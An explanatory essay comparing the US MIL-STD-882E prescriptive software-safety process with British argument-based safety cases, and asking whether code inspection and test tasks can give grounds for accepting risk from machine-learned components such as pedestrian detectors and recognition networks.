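# Prescriptive process standards and argument-based assurance for military machine learning

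## Two ways to show that military software is safe enough

Software safety assurance is the work of showing, before a military system enters service, that its software will not cause an unacceptable amount of accidental death, injury or damage. Nobody can remove every danger from a fighter aircraft or an ammunition truck, so someone must decide whether to accept the risk that remains. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, sets the rules for that decision. Before a program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, an official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk, and the program must record the acceptance.

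That official did not build the software and cannot inspect every line of it, so he or she depends on what the developer provides. American and British military traditions differ on what that should be. American practice centres on activities the developer must carry out, with more analysis and testing required for more dangerous software. British practice centres on a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use. Both traditions developed around software that programmers wrote instruction by instruction. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and officials now need grounds for accepting the risk of those systems too.

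### What the official accepts

The Department of Defense defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. For example, a supply truck that drives itself around a large army base might use a camera to find people in its path. If the truck rolls towards a soldier whom the camera software has missed, that is a hazard, and the collision is the mishap. The word "unintentional" excludes the harm that weapons are meant to do, so a shell that bursts in the barrel is a mishap but one that kills the enemy soldier the gunner aimed at is not.

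Mishap risk is the severity of a mishap combined with the probability that it will happen. The term comes from the 2000 edition of the US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety*; the next edition, from 2012, calls it "risk". A collision that could kill a soldier counts as Catastrophic, the highest of four severity categories, as does any loss of $10 million or more. If engineers rate the collision's probability as Remote, meaning unlikely but possible during the life of one truck, a table in the standard gives a risk level of Serious. The level is High if the probability is one step higher, and Medium if it is one step lower, at Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Engineers can get the risk of a potentially fatal hazard below Medium only by eliminating the hazard.

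Finding people and braking for them is a safety-significant function of the truck because its failure could contribute to a mishap, whereas logging fuel use is not. Engineers can often estimate the probability that a brake valve will fail by counting past failures. The Department of Defense holds that historical data can't provide such an estimate for a single software function, so it rates software by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has over the hazard (its software control category). It then sets a list of analysis and test tasks, called the level of rigor, based on those ratings.

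The more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. Under the scheme that accompanied the 2000 edition, a program manager could accept medium risk, a program executive officer serious risk, and the acquisition executive of the service high risk. In the U.S. Navy (2007), an Assistant Secretary of the Navy could accept high risk. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. For the truck, that representative would speak for the base's truck drivers and military police. If accident reports later show that the engineers rated a hazard too low, an official must accept the risk again at its revised level.

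This scheme sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The quality of a decision to accept risk therefore depends heavily on the quality of the grounds for it.

British officials face a similar decision. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), the fourth issue of Defence Standard 00-56 (Def Stan 00-56), requires contractors to reduce every safety risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British safety law for the point at which further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Duty Holder, the person responsible for the system's safety on the government's side, must formally agree that the contractor has reached that point before the work proceeds.

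### How developers make a learned component

The truck's pedestrian detector would probably be built with supervised learning, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes using the similar example of a road-sign detector. Developers first collect camera frames, and people label them by drawing a box around each pedestrian and marking what the box contains. A high-definition frame consists of more than six million numbers. The training set is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a frame and each y its label. The developers assume that some unknown function f links the two, so that y = f(x), and they look for a function h that approximates f. A computer searches for h by adjusting a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from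 the right ones. The developers then test the model on frames they kept out of training, because they want it to generalise, meaning to give good answers on inputs that were not in its training data. If the model does badly in rain or at dusk, they may gather more frames from those conditions and train it again.

Testers of written code compare its behaviour with a specification, a statement of what the software should do in each situation. A programmer might write that the truck must brake whenever an object stands within 20 metres, and a reviewer can trace that rule to a requirement and test it at 19 metres and at 21. Nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for what a pedestrian looks like across six million numbers, so engineers use a learned component instead. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a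 report for the US Navy, point out that the specification of such a component is only implicit in the data and the training objective, and ask what a tester should then check it against. The data are also finite, while a base road can present an unlimited variety of scenes, so they expect the component to perform worse in the field than laboratory tests indicate. If the training frames contain no soldier in snow camouflage, the detector may miss one in January, and an inspector who searches the program afterwards will find no faulty line. Programmers of ordinary software also forget cases, but a reviewer can notice the gap by reading the specification. Engineers can narrow the problem by setting bounds within which any learned behaviour would be safe, such as a speed limit on the truck, though Kroll and Berzins warn that claims of safety within such bounds rest on assumptions that are hard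 to validate.

### Required activities and written arguments

A prescriptive process standard states which activities a developer must carry out, usually requiring more of them as the danger rises. The developer hands over the resulting hazard analyses, design and code reviews, and test reports. The reviewer checks that the developer did each activity competently and dealt with any problems it turned up. For the truck, the reviewer would look for an analysis of the braking requirements and tests aimed specifically at safety, among other things.

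Under this method, if the contractor leaves required software tasks undone, the Department of Defense assigns the gap a risk level according to how critical the software is. The program manager must then either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that an official can accept the risk at that level. The harder case is a contractor who completes every task on a list that was wrong for the system. The contractor is bound only by tasks named in the contract, and so has done what the government bought. The fault then lies with the people who wrote the standard or chose the tasks, possibly years before anyone thought of putting a learned component in a truck.

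Argument-based assurance uses an assurance case to show that a system is acceptable. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call an assurance case for safety a safety case. The Ministry of Defence requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment. The contractor for the truck might claim that it is safe on the roads of one base, in daylight, below a certain speed. The contractor would support this claim by arguing that the detector finds pedestrians early enough, that the brakes stop the truck in the distance left, and that the truck halts if the camera fails. Test results and brake trials would support these smaller claims. The reviewer judges whether the evidence establishes the smaller claims and whether those claims, if true, establish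 the main one.

Under Def Stan 00-56, the contractor must demonstrate that its search for hazards was adequate, its techniques were suitable and its evidence is sufficient, and it must close any gap in the reasoning. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on the British standard, ranks the sufficiency of evidence among the subtlest questions in building a safety argument. If a reviewer accepts a weak argument, the burden of its flaws falls on the Duty Holder and the crews, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft before one caught fire and crashed in 2006.

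### Where the two traditions come from

American system safety grew out of the missile programs. McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* traces it to a 1962 document on ballistic missiles and notes that engineers had previously done their safety analyses after the fact. The Department of Defense issued the first MIL-STD-882 in July 1969. The department added hazard probabilities and risk acceptance in 1977 and individual tasks in 1984, then combined the hardware and software tasks in the 1993 edition, *System Safety Program Requirements*.

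The 2000 edition broke with this history by removing the tasks and keeping eight general steps. The department was reforming the way it bought equipment and wanted to tell contractors what to achieve but let them choose the method. Many practitioners thought the result was too weak. McAllister and Turner, one from the Air Force and the other from the manufacturer Raytheon, said, "We overdid it". Their slides described drafts that restored the tasks and a plan to publish by the winter of 2005, but the department did not publish MIL-STD-882E until May 2012.

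The 2012 text remains in force with one amendment, Change 1, which GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) dates to 27 September 2023. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported for the Pentagon that a joint working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and could recommend revising it, cancelling it or replacing it with a civilian standard. If the department chose revision, the Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in increments. A local safety rule that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May 2026 for one of its test centres still cites MIL-STD-882E.

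British defence moved in the opposite direction. In 1991 the Ministry of Defence issued two interim standards, Def Stan 00-55 for the production of safety-critical software and Def Stan 00-56 for hazard analysis. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* recounts how 00-55 in particular became a forum where British software engineers argued over their hopes and fears about formal methods, the use of mathematical specification and proof to show that a program is correct. The ministry revised both standards later in the decade. In December 2004 it published a third issue of 00-56, which also superseded 00-55. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes the change as a move from mandating specific processes to setting goals, with suppliers justifying their systems through safety cases. She saw an advantage for systems with commercial off-the-shelf components,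 whose makers had never followed a military process, and a drawback in the new skills that suppliers and buyers would have to learn. The 2007 issue kept this approach and dropped the "interim" label.

The British change was also hard to carry out for software. Jolliffe (2014) writes in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that the ministry declared the old software standard obsolete on 29 April 2005. People expected Def Stan 00-56 to supply guidance on safety-related software instead, but several attempts to write that guidance failed to give the ministry what it needed. Engineers kept downloading the obsolete standard in large numbers, and the ministry decided to issue a new version. A later Ministry of Defence bulletin lists the new 00-55 alongside a sixth issue of 00-56, which is still goal-based. Each country has tried to do without detailed requirements for software and then brought some of them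 back.

### A difference of degree

Prescriptive standards and argument-based assurance overlap in practice. A program that adopts MIL-STD-882E without naming any tasks in the contract is bound only by the definitions and general requirements, and even the standard's risk tables can be replaced with tailored ones if the relevant military department formally approves. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance (2025)*, a paper on applying a road-vehicle safety standard to military vehicles, describes MIL-STD-882E as a general method that does little to define specific ways to reduce risk. Contracts can also call for a safety assessment report, a document close to a safety case, in which the contractor sets out the remaining hazards, the test results and a statement on whether the system is ready to test or operate.

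In Britain, Def Stan 00-56 imposes a good deal of process on contractors, who must have a safety management plan, a hazard log, a safety committee and a table showing whether they have complied with each clause. The older, prescriptive Def Stan 00-55 already had a clause headed "Software Safety Case", according to the contents list in Standards.ie's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. It has six stages and prescribes activities for each.

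The two approaches still differ in that a British contractor must explain why the evidence is sufficient to show that the system is safe. The Department of Defense requires its safety assessment report to include analyses, test results, a summary of the risk from each hazard and the statement of readiness, but not this explanation. An American official could therefore receive a complete and honest report on the truck's pedestrian detector and still have to work out alone whether the tests covered enough of the people and weather the truck will encounter.

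## How MIL-STD-882E turns a hazard into required tasks

MIL-STD-882E gives an American official a rule for how much analysis and testing software needs, but no argument that the tests were sufficient. Engineers rate how severe the worst mishap could be and how much control the software has over it. A matrix combines the two ratings into a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5. Each index has a minimum set of tasks, called the level of rigor. The Department of Defense put this procedure in the standard's general requirements, which bind every program whose contract cites the standard.

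### Why engineers rate control instead of probability

A brake valve wears out in service, and engineers can estimate its reliability by counting past failures. Software doesn't wear out, and it usually fails because of a mistake that can stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it. The Department of Defense adds that most software is specific to one application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they would a valve's. A learned component is a partial exception, because its developers measure an error rate on test data, but that rate holds in the field only if conditions there resemble the test data.

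*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives more detailed guidance. It was issued by the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, a body that reviews software safety in joint programs. The guide advises that engineers need not assign a probability to a software cause. If they still want to draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a mishap back through the combinations of failures that could produce it, the guide advises setting the probability of software failure to 1.

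Suppose the self-driving supply truck also has a laser scanner, independent of the camera, which fails to stop the truck once in a thousand times that someone is in its path. If the engineers assume that the camera software always misses the person, the probability of a collision is 1 × 0.001, or one in a thousand. Without the scanner, it is 1. Nobody believes the software always fails, but the calculation shows the engineers how much of the truck's safety depends on the software and how much on everything else.

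Control has the same role in the criticality index. The matrix behind the index looks much like the risk matrix, but the Department of Defense warns that the index does not measure risk. A High risk is a reason to change the design or send the decision to a senior official, whereas an index of 1 means only that the software needs the most analysis and testing before anyone can judge its risk.

### The package-delivery robots

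*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies the procedure to a fictional system whose parts come from research under way at several naval commands. The US Navy's ordnance safety office funded the work.

Two robots with identical performance each carry a package to the same person. Pickup trucks take them part of the way, and they walk the rest, timed to arrive together. They follow GPS waypoints that a machine-learned planning tool has produced. At a certain distance from the recipient, a switching function passes navigation to a convolutional neural network, a type of learned component suited to images, which searches colour and infrared pictures for the recipient. It may be raining, and there are other people in the streets, some of whom look very like the recipient in profile. Because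 the packages are hazardous and valuable, delivery to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. Nagy and Sivapragasam call the network a "seeker", the word missile engineers use for the part that finds the target, which may hint at the sort of weapon the exercise represents.

Engineers start with a functional hazard analysis, in which they list everything the system does and work out what would happen if each function failed. This analysis is one of the numbered tasks that apply only if the contract names them, although the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities report that virtually every safety review authority expects to see one. The Authorities tell engineers to consider whether a function could fail to happen when it should, happen wrongly, happen out of sequence, or happen at the wrong time.

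For the robots' network the results differ a good deal:

- If the network finds nobody, the robot stands in the street with its package, which is awkward but may hurt no one.
- If it matches the wrong face, a passer-by receives something dangerous.
- If the robot releases the package before the network has finished its search, anyone nearby could pick it up.
- If the switching function starts the network too early, the network must tell people apart from a distance at which many of them look alike.

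The engineers give the function the severity of its worst outcome. Below Catastrophic, the Department of Defense defines a Critical mishap as one that could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A Marginal mishap could cause someone to miss at least a day of work, or cost at least $100,000. Anything smaller is Negligible. Each category also covers a degree of environmental damage. Because a wrong delivery is Catastrophic, recipient recognition is a safety-critical function. This is the more serious of the two kinds of safety-significant function, since safety-related functions can cause only Marginal or Negligible mishaps.

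The engineers then trace each function to the software that carries it out. The GPS navigation, the switching function and the neural network therefore get separate ratings, and only some of them use machine learning.

### Five categories of control

The second rating is the software control category. The Department of Defense defines five, and each can be matched to a different design for the robots.

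Software is Autonomous (category 1) if it controls hardware that could cause a mishap and no person or other system can detect a fault and safely intervene in time. The network would be Autonomous if the robot released its package as soon as the network reported a match.

Software is Semi-Autonomous (category 2) if it controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. A soldier who watches the video feed and can halt the robot before it reaches the person would be such a mechanism. The category also includes software that only displays information, if an operator must act on it immediately to prevent a mishap.

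Redundant Fault Tolerant software (category 3) issues commands that someone or something else must complete, and the design includes redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition the engineers have defined. For example, the package might stay locked until a soldier has compared the video with a photograph and a radio tag on the recipient has returned the right code. A design with no human in it could also qualify, because the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities define the "control entity" that completes a command as a human, software logic or logic built into a chip.

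Influential software (category 4) produces safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap. A display of rain forecasts for the delivery route might qualify. Software with No Safety Impact (category 5), such as a program that prints delivery receipts, controls nothing dangerous and supplies no safety-related information.

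Choosing a category takes judgement because engineers must weigh how complex the software is as well as who can overrule it. The Department of Defense's notes on its definitions describe Autonomous software as including complex functions with interacting parallel processors and many interfaces, and Semi-Autonomous software as moderately complex. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about which category applies.

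Independence is also easy to overestimate. The second robot is a weak check on the first, even though both must find the same person, because the two perform identically and a stranger whom one network mistakes for the recipient would probably fool the other. A radio tag works on a different principle and makes a better check. But the engineers would have to assess the tag reader too, because the Department of Defense counts any item that guards against a Catastrophic hazard as safety-critical.

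### The matrix and the tasks

With both ratings in hand, the engineers read the software criticality index from this matrix:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-Autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No Safety Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

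Only three of the twenty combinations give an index of 1. Software that runs with no supervision at all gets an index of 3 if the worst it can do is Marginal. The index then fixes the minimum tasks, and also the risk level that the program must record if it leaves those tasks out:

| Index | Minimum tasks | Risk level if tasks are unspecified or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth for safety | High |
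| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth for safety | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth for safety | Medium |
| 4 | Test for safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

The requirements state what the software must do, the architecture is how it is divided into connected parts, and the design is how each part works. Engineers analyse the requirements and architecture at index 3, also analyse the design at index 2, and also analyse the code at index 1. They test for safety at every index except 5. For the robots, safety testing would mean putting lookalikes in front of the cameras in rain and poor light, as well as counting how many packages arrive.

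If the network is Autonomous, its index is 1, and the program must do all four analyses and the in-depth testing. Adding the soldier with the stop button makes the network Semi-Autonomous, but the index and the required tasks stay the same. The index improves to 2 only when the design has redundant, independent checks and something other than the network must complete the release. The program must then analyse the requirements, architecture and design and do the in-depth testing, but the standard no longer requires it to analyse the code. According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, software that controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information, and whose failure could be catastrophic, cannot get a better category than Redundant Fault Tolerant.

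Designers can also reduce the severity. If they sealed the package so that a stranger could suffer at worst a permanent partial disability, the mishap would be Critical, and the index would be 1 for an Autonomous network, 2 for a Semi-Autonomous one and 3 for a Redundant Fault Tolerant one. Nagy and Sivapragasam urge designers to reduce either the severity or the software's control, partly because they doubt that anyone can carry out all the index 1 tasks on a neural network.

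The Department of Defense defines the level of rigor as the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for "a sufficient level of confidence" that a function will perform as required. The matrix therefore sets in advance how much work is sufficient for the robots and every other system with the same two ratings. This gives the buyer consistency and lets a contractor estimate the cost of the work before bidding.

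### Skipped tasks and finished ones

The risk level in the last column of the second table applies no matter who is at fault. If the government's program office never wrote the index 1 tasks into the robots' contract, or the contractor ran out of money halfway through them, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as High. It must then either pay for the tasks or ask an official to accept that risk.

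In the ordinary risk matrix, a Catastrophic hazard is High only if the mishap is at least Occasional, meaning likely to happen sometime in the life of one item. A program that skips the tasks for an Autonomous network gets a High rating, so it must in effect treat a wrong delivery as that likely. For a Redundant Fault Tolerant network the level is Serious, which for a Catastrophic hazard corresponds to a Remote likelihood. A contractor who has finished nine-tenths of the index 1 tasks gets the same High rating as one who has done none, although their evidence is very different.

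If the program does complete the tasks, engineers use the results to judge how much the software adds to the risk of the whole system. For this judgment, the Department of Defense gives only guidance and example criteria, which depend on how many safeguards would remain after a software defect appeared. Suppose testers find that the network accepts a lookalike in heavy rain. The contribution to risk is High if no independent interlock would keep that error from causing a wrong delivery, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain.

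As with the control categories, engineers count the safeguards between the software and the mishap. They must also assess their confidence in each safety-significant function and treat insufficient evidence as a risk. The guidance gives no measure of when evidence is insufficient, so the engineers and the official who accepts the risk must decide.

### What the implementation guide adds

MIL-STD-882E describes the tasks for each index in one sentence. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities wrote a guide to help government buyers and contractors turn those sentences into work that a contract can require. The guide sets out thirteen steps, from the buyer's first safety management plan to support for the system after fielding. An appendix lists individual activities, along with who does each one, the indices it applies to and the document it should produce.

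Six activities in the requirements phase apply at every index from 4 to 1. In one, engineers collect general safety rules from other standards and make them specific to the system. For example, they could turn a rule that the system must start in a known, safe state into a requirement that a robot's package lock stays closed whenever the robot restarts. In another, they trace every safety requirement to the hazard it addresses. A joint review of the requirements for correctness and completeness applies only at indices 3 to 1. An independent review of the safety requirements takes place if the contract requires it.

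Code-level analysis distinguishes index 1 from the other indices. Engineers identify the functions with that index, find the code modules that implement them, decide what the analysis should establish, and then review the code with specialists. Using a list of questions in the guide, they check whether the code implements the intended function correctly, with the right timing and order, and whether it handles abnormal inputs. They also look for unused code, unintended functions, and ways that corrupted data could lead to a wrong decision. A 2018 revision changed this part of the guide, after the Navy asked the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to review the previous edition.

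Index 1 also requires stricter testing. Nagy and Sivapragasam, citing the 2017 edition of the guide, list modified condition/decision coverage "or equivalent testing" as part of the work. Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. This kind requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

Suppose a robot releases its package only if the network reports a match, the robot has stopped walking and the second robot has arrived. Three conditions that are each true or false can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough:

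| Test | Network reports a match | Robot has stopped | Second robot has arrived | Package released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If a programmer had written "or" in place of one of the "ands", at least one of these tests would give the wrong result. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For twenty conditions, that is 21 tests against more than a million. The method suits the release rule well because the rule is ordinary code, but it is much less clear what the method would measure inside the network that reports the match.

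At every index where testing applies, testers should try the software in normal and abnormal conditions and confirm that it does nothing undocumented. They should also check that it can detect faults and report them to whoever must respond.

The buyer and the contractor can tailor the list if both approve and they record their reasons. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities recommend changing the indices at which an activity applies rather than its wording. Their example is a rushed program with a very large number of requirements, which might limit its joint review to the safety-critical ones. They accept that budgets and schedules may influence these choices, but warn that this is likely to increase safety risk. Under Department of Defense guidance, a tailored matrix should still meet or exceed the standard tasks.

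The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities treat the buyer's approval of the contractor's task list as agreement that the tasks will provide the necessary assurance if the contractor carries them out and can prove it. The contractor must later be able to answer "How did you meet LOR requirements?" and "Where is the evidence?", both of which are about whether the work was done. Anyone who thinks the list itself is wrong for a neural network would do best to object before the buyer approves it, which normally happens early in the program. The guide also allows the contract to call for a safety case instead of the usual safety assessment report.

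### The standard's present status

The software procedure has probably stayed as it was in 2012. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the passages that Change 1 altered in September 2023, and the software paragraphs are not among them. The amendment was meant to add the protection of civilians to safety reviews, as a Pentagon action plan had ordered. The joint working group had meanwhile examined 31 civilian standards as possible replacements. It found only GEIA-STD-0010 worth evaluating in full and rejected it in December 2022, partly because that standard had no mandatory risk matrix and its language would not bind a contractor. When DeLuca and Vega reported the 62 gaps in October 2024, the department had still not decided whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it, or replace parts of it with references to civilian standards.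 If it chose revision, MIL-STD-882G would follow MIL-STD-882F. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering*, an undated web page online in late 2025, still lists the group's work as updating the standard, and gives autonomous systems and artificial intelligence as reasons to develop the discipline further. In June 2026 GlobalSpec listed Change 1 as the current edition. Neither the web page nor GlobalSpec gives a date for a successor.

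## Whether learned components break the task model

The sharpest doubts about applying these tasks to learned components come from engineers who work with the standard. Nagy and Sivapragasam judged that if a machine-learned function could cause a catastrophic mishap, its developers would probably find the full index 1 tasks impossible, which would leave "a considerable gap in software safety". Their reasoning, together with that of Kroll and Berzins, amounts to an argument with four premises:

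1. For the most critical software, an official's confidence comes from engineers who have inspected the requirements, architecture, design and code.
2. A learned component has no explicit specification of its behaviour and no decision logic that a person can read.
3. Engineers therefore either cannot inspect it or can inspect it without finding out whether it is safe.
4. The Department of Defense names no substitute for inspection in MIL-STD-882E.

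If all of this is true, the contractor's completion of the task list gives an official poor grounds for accepting the risk of the package robots. But each premise is true of some systems and too strong for others.

### Where the confidence comes from

Code inspection matters because it covers cases that nobody tested. Testing the supply truck's 20-metre braking rule at 19 and 21 metres shows an engineer what happens at those two distances, while reading the rule's code shows what happens at every distance. According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, engineers use code review and automated code checks to gain a rigorous understanding of how ordinary software will act in a given situation.

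The first premise still leaves out much of what an official relies on. Testing is mandatory at every index from 4 to 1, and testers can run a learned component as easily as any other program. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities also give software safety work two aims: to develop the software rigorously enough to create confidence in it, and to write safety requirements that address the specific software causes of each hazard. Engineers can pursue the second aim without knowing how a network recognises a face. For example, they can require that the package stay locked until a radio tag returns the right code, then read and test the ordinary program that controls the lock.

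The argument also weakens as the index rises. Software at index 4 needs only safety testing, so using a learned component rules out none of the required tasks. At index 3 engineers must analyse the requirements and the architecture, which they can do for a system that contains a neural network. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a ground surveillance system whose learned models detect people and vehicles in video. If its operators used those detections as one source among several and never had to act on them to prevent a mishap, the models would get an index of 3 at worst. The argument applies fully to functions such as the robots' recipient recognition, where an error could kill someone and there are few safeguards to prevent it.

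### What a learned component has instead of a specification

The Department of Defense says that completing the tasks increases confidence that software will "perform as specified", which presupposes a specification. Kroll and Berzins explain that engineers can specify ordinary software in two ways. They can list the required output for each input, as in a table of all eight combinations for the robots' release rule, or they can state the method, such as "release the package only if all three conditions hold". Verification then checks the program against the specification, and validation checks whether the specification captures what people wanted.

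A learned component is specified only implicitly, by its data and training objective. Kroll and Berzins point out that such an objective does not specify which behaviour to produce, only that the result should score as well as possible on that measure. Suppose two versions of the robots' network each make 100 mistakes on 10,000 test images, an error rate of 1%. One spreads its mistakes evenly, while the other makes all of them on the 500 images taken in rain, where its error rate is 20%. Both have the same average, so they satisfy the objective equally well. An engineer who wants to reject the second version must add a requirement about rain, which the objective does not contain.

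Verifying a network against its data can also hide a mistake in validation. If the people who gathered the images forgot to include rain, the network could match every label and still be dangerous in the rain.

More recent work both confirms and revises this part of the argument. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies committee wrote that each learned component is specified by its training examples, and that this specification is always incomplete. Developers fill the gaps by assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels, but some learning methods do not guarantee this. The committee also describes a system for telling bears from dogs that had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear, a pattern that was present in its images but had nothing to do with the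 animals.

The committee nevertheless treats the data as something engineers can specify. It recommends that designers state, for each situation the system will meet, how much data the component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. A reviewer could read this requirement and notice that it omitted rain, but could not learn from it what the network does with rainy images. So the premise that a learned component has no specification is too strong. It usually has an incomplete one, and in many programs the data is the best specification written down.

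Kroll and Berzins also show that the problem extends beyond learning. Programmers of an expert system write facts and rules of deduction by hand, but the specification is still implicit because an inference engine combines them in ways the programmers may not have foreseen. Someone can at least read each rule, whereas a network's parameters are millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. The Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions together with computer data, so the parameters fall within the standard, but an inspector would learn almost nothing about safety from reading them.

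Some critics of the standard attribute the difficulty to nondeterminism instead. Green quotes the cover letter of a January 2021 draft of MIL-STD-882F, which says that software hazard analysis has long assumed that software is deterministic and that "That is no longer the case". This is true of components that keep learning in the field, and tests in March may reveal little about how such a component behaves in June. But most networks can run with their parameters frozen. A frozen network on the same hardware generally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so it is deterministic in the ordinary sense and its test results are repeatable. Its developers still cannot predict its answer to a new image without running it, so the problem of inspection remains.

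### Three learned functions

Nagy and Sivapragasam accept that engineers could in theory test every input of some learned functions, but think the computing time makes even small systems almost impossible to analyse. That time depends on the number of possible inputs, which varies enormously. The table assumes a computer that tests a million inputs a second.

| Learned function | Possible inputs | Time to try them all |
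|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to one 12-bit sensor | 4,096 | 0.004 seconds |
| Classifier with 17 yes-or-no inputs | 131,072 | 0.13 seconds |
| The same, where any input may be missing | About 129 million | About 2 minutes |
| Classifier with 17 inputs of ten levels each | 10¹⁷ | About 3,200 years |
| Network that reads one high-definition frame | A number with about 15 million digits | Out of reach |

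#### A fitted curve

Suppose the supply truck has a sensor that reports brake temperature as one of 4,096 values, and a curve fitted to trial data turns each reading into an allowance for extra stopping distance. If the curve is a straight line, y = a + bx, two numbers determine every allowance. Engineers can compute all 4,096 allowances and compare each with the longest stopping distance they measured near that temperature. They then have a complete list of inputs and outputs, which is one of the two kinds of specification that Kroll and Berzins describe, so it no longer matters much that a computer chose a and b.

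Nagy and Sivapragasam argue that developers who already have every point that will ever occur have no reason to fit a regression line, and they prefer traditional code wherever it can do the job. This advice is sensible but leaves out a common case, in which engineers know every possible reading but have measured the right allowance at only some of them. A fitted curve then supplies the allowances in between, and the engineers can still check all of its outputs against a safe limit. The assurance comes from that limit, so the engineers must be able to justify it.

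#### A small classifier

The mission planner in the naval study is a realistic example. One of its functions uses 17 attributes to choose among five kinds of mathematical model, and the researchers analysed a version that used Naïve Bayes, one of the simplest learning methods. For each class c, the method multiplies the probability of the class by the probability of each observed attribute within it, P(c) × P(x₁|c) × … × P(x₁₇|c), and picks the class with the largest product. If every attribute were a yes-or-no question, the model would consist of 85 conditional probabilities and five class probabilities, and an analyst could read them all and check whether any looked wrong.

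The project had 15,000 training samples, which could cover at most 11% of the 131,072 combinations of 17 yes-or-no answers. A computer could run the rest in a moment, or in a couple of minutes if any attribute could also be missing, as the researchers expected in the field. Deciding the right answers would take longer. A specialist who spent ten seconds on each combination would need about nine 40-hour weeks. Engineers could shorten this by writing rules that every acceptable answer must satisfy and having the computer list the exceptions. Inspection and exhaustive testing are both possible for such a component, and the second premise fails.

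Exhaustive testing is feasible only while the inputs stay coarse. If each attribute had ten levels, it would take thousands of years, although the analyst could still read the model's several hundred probabilities. A component can therefore be readable or testable without being both.

#### A deep image network

The premise fits the robots' recipient recognition and the truck's pedestrian detector well. Nobody can test either system on every possible frame, and the National Academies committee notes that it is unclear how engineers would specify that an image contains a car, either by meaning or by the network's internal numbers.

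Researchers can sometimes prove that a network's answer will stay the same if an image changes by less than a set amount. But the committee calls the classes of change that these proofs cover highly restrictive, and says the methods do not scale to large, deep networks. It concludes that engineers must rely on testing. The committee found that researchers had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of how networks cope with images altered to deceive them.

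A hand-written program that searched the same frames for people would have just as many inputs, and its programmers would have no better definition of a person. But they could read the program to see which shapes and colours they had told it to look for. Engineers have to run experiments to find out what the network relies on, as in the example of the bears and the snow.

Another weakness of the robots' network is that its designers planned to train it mostly on synthetic pictures of people against synthetic backgrounds. The National Academies committee lists this as a known cause of poor performance, because simulated scenes differ from real ones in ways the developers may not notice.

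### What engineers can still inspect

Nagy and Sivapragasam write that engineers cannot analyse a trained system with current methods. That is nearly true of a deep network, but engineers can analyse much of the system around it. They can check the requirements for missing conditions and the architecture to see whether the package lock depends on the network alone. They can also read the program that trains the network and the one that runs it on the robot, and would sometimes find serious faults there. For example, the training program might store colours in the order red, green, blue while the robot's camera supplies blue, green, red. The network would then receive images with red and blue swapped, and an inspector could find the cause by comparing two lines of code.

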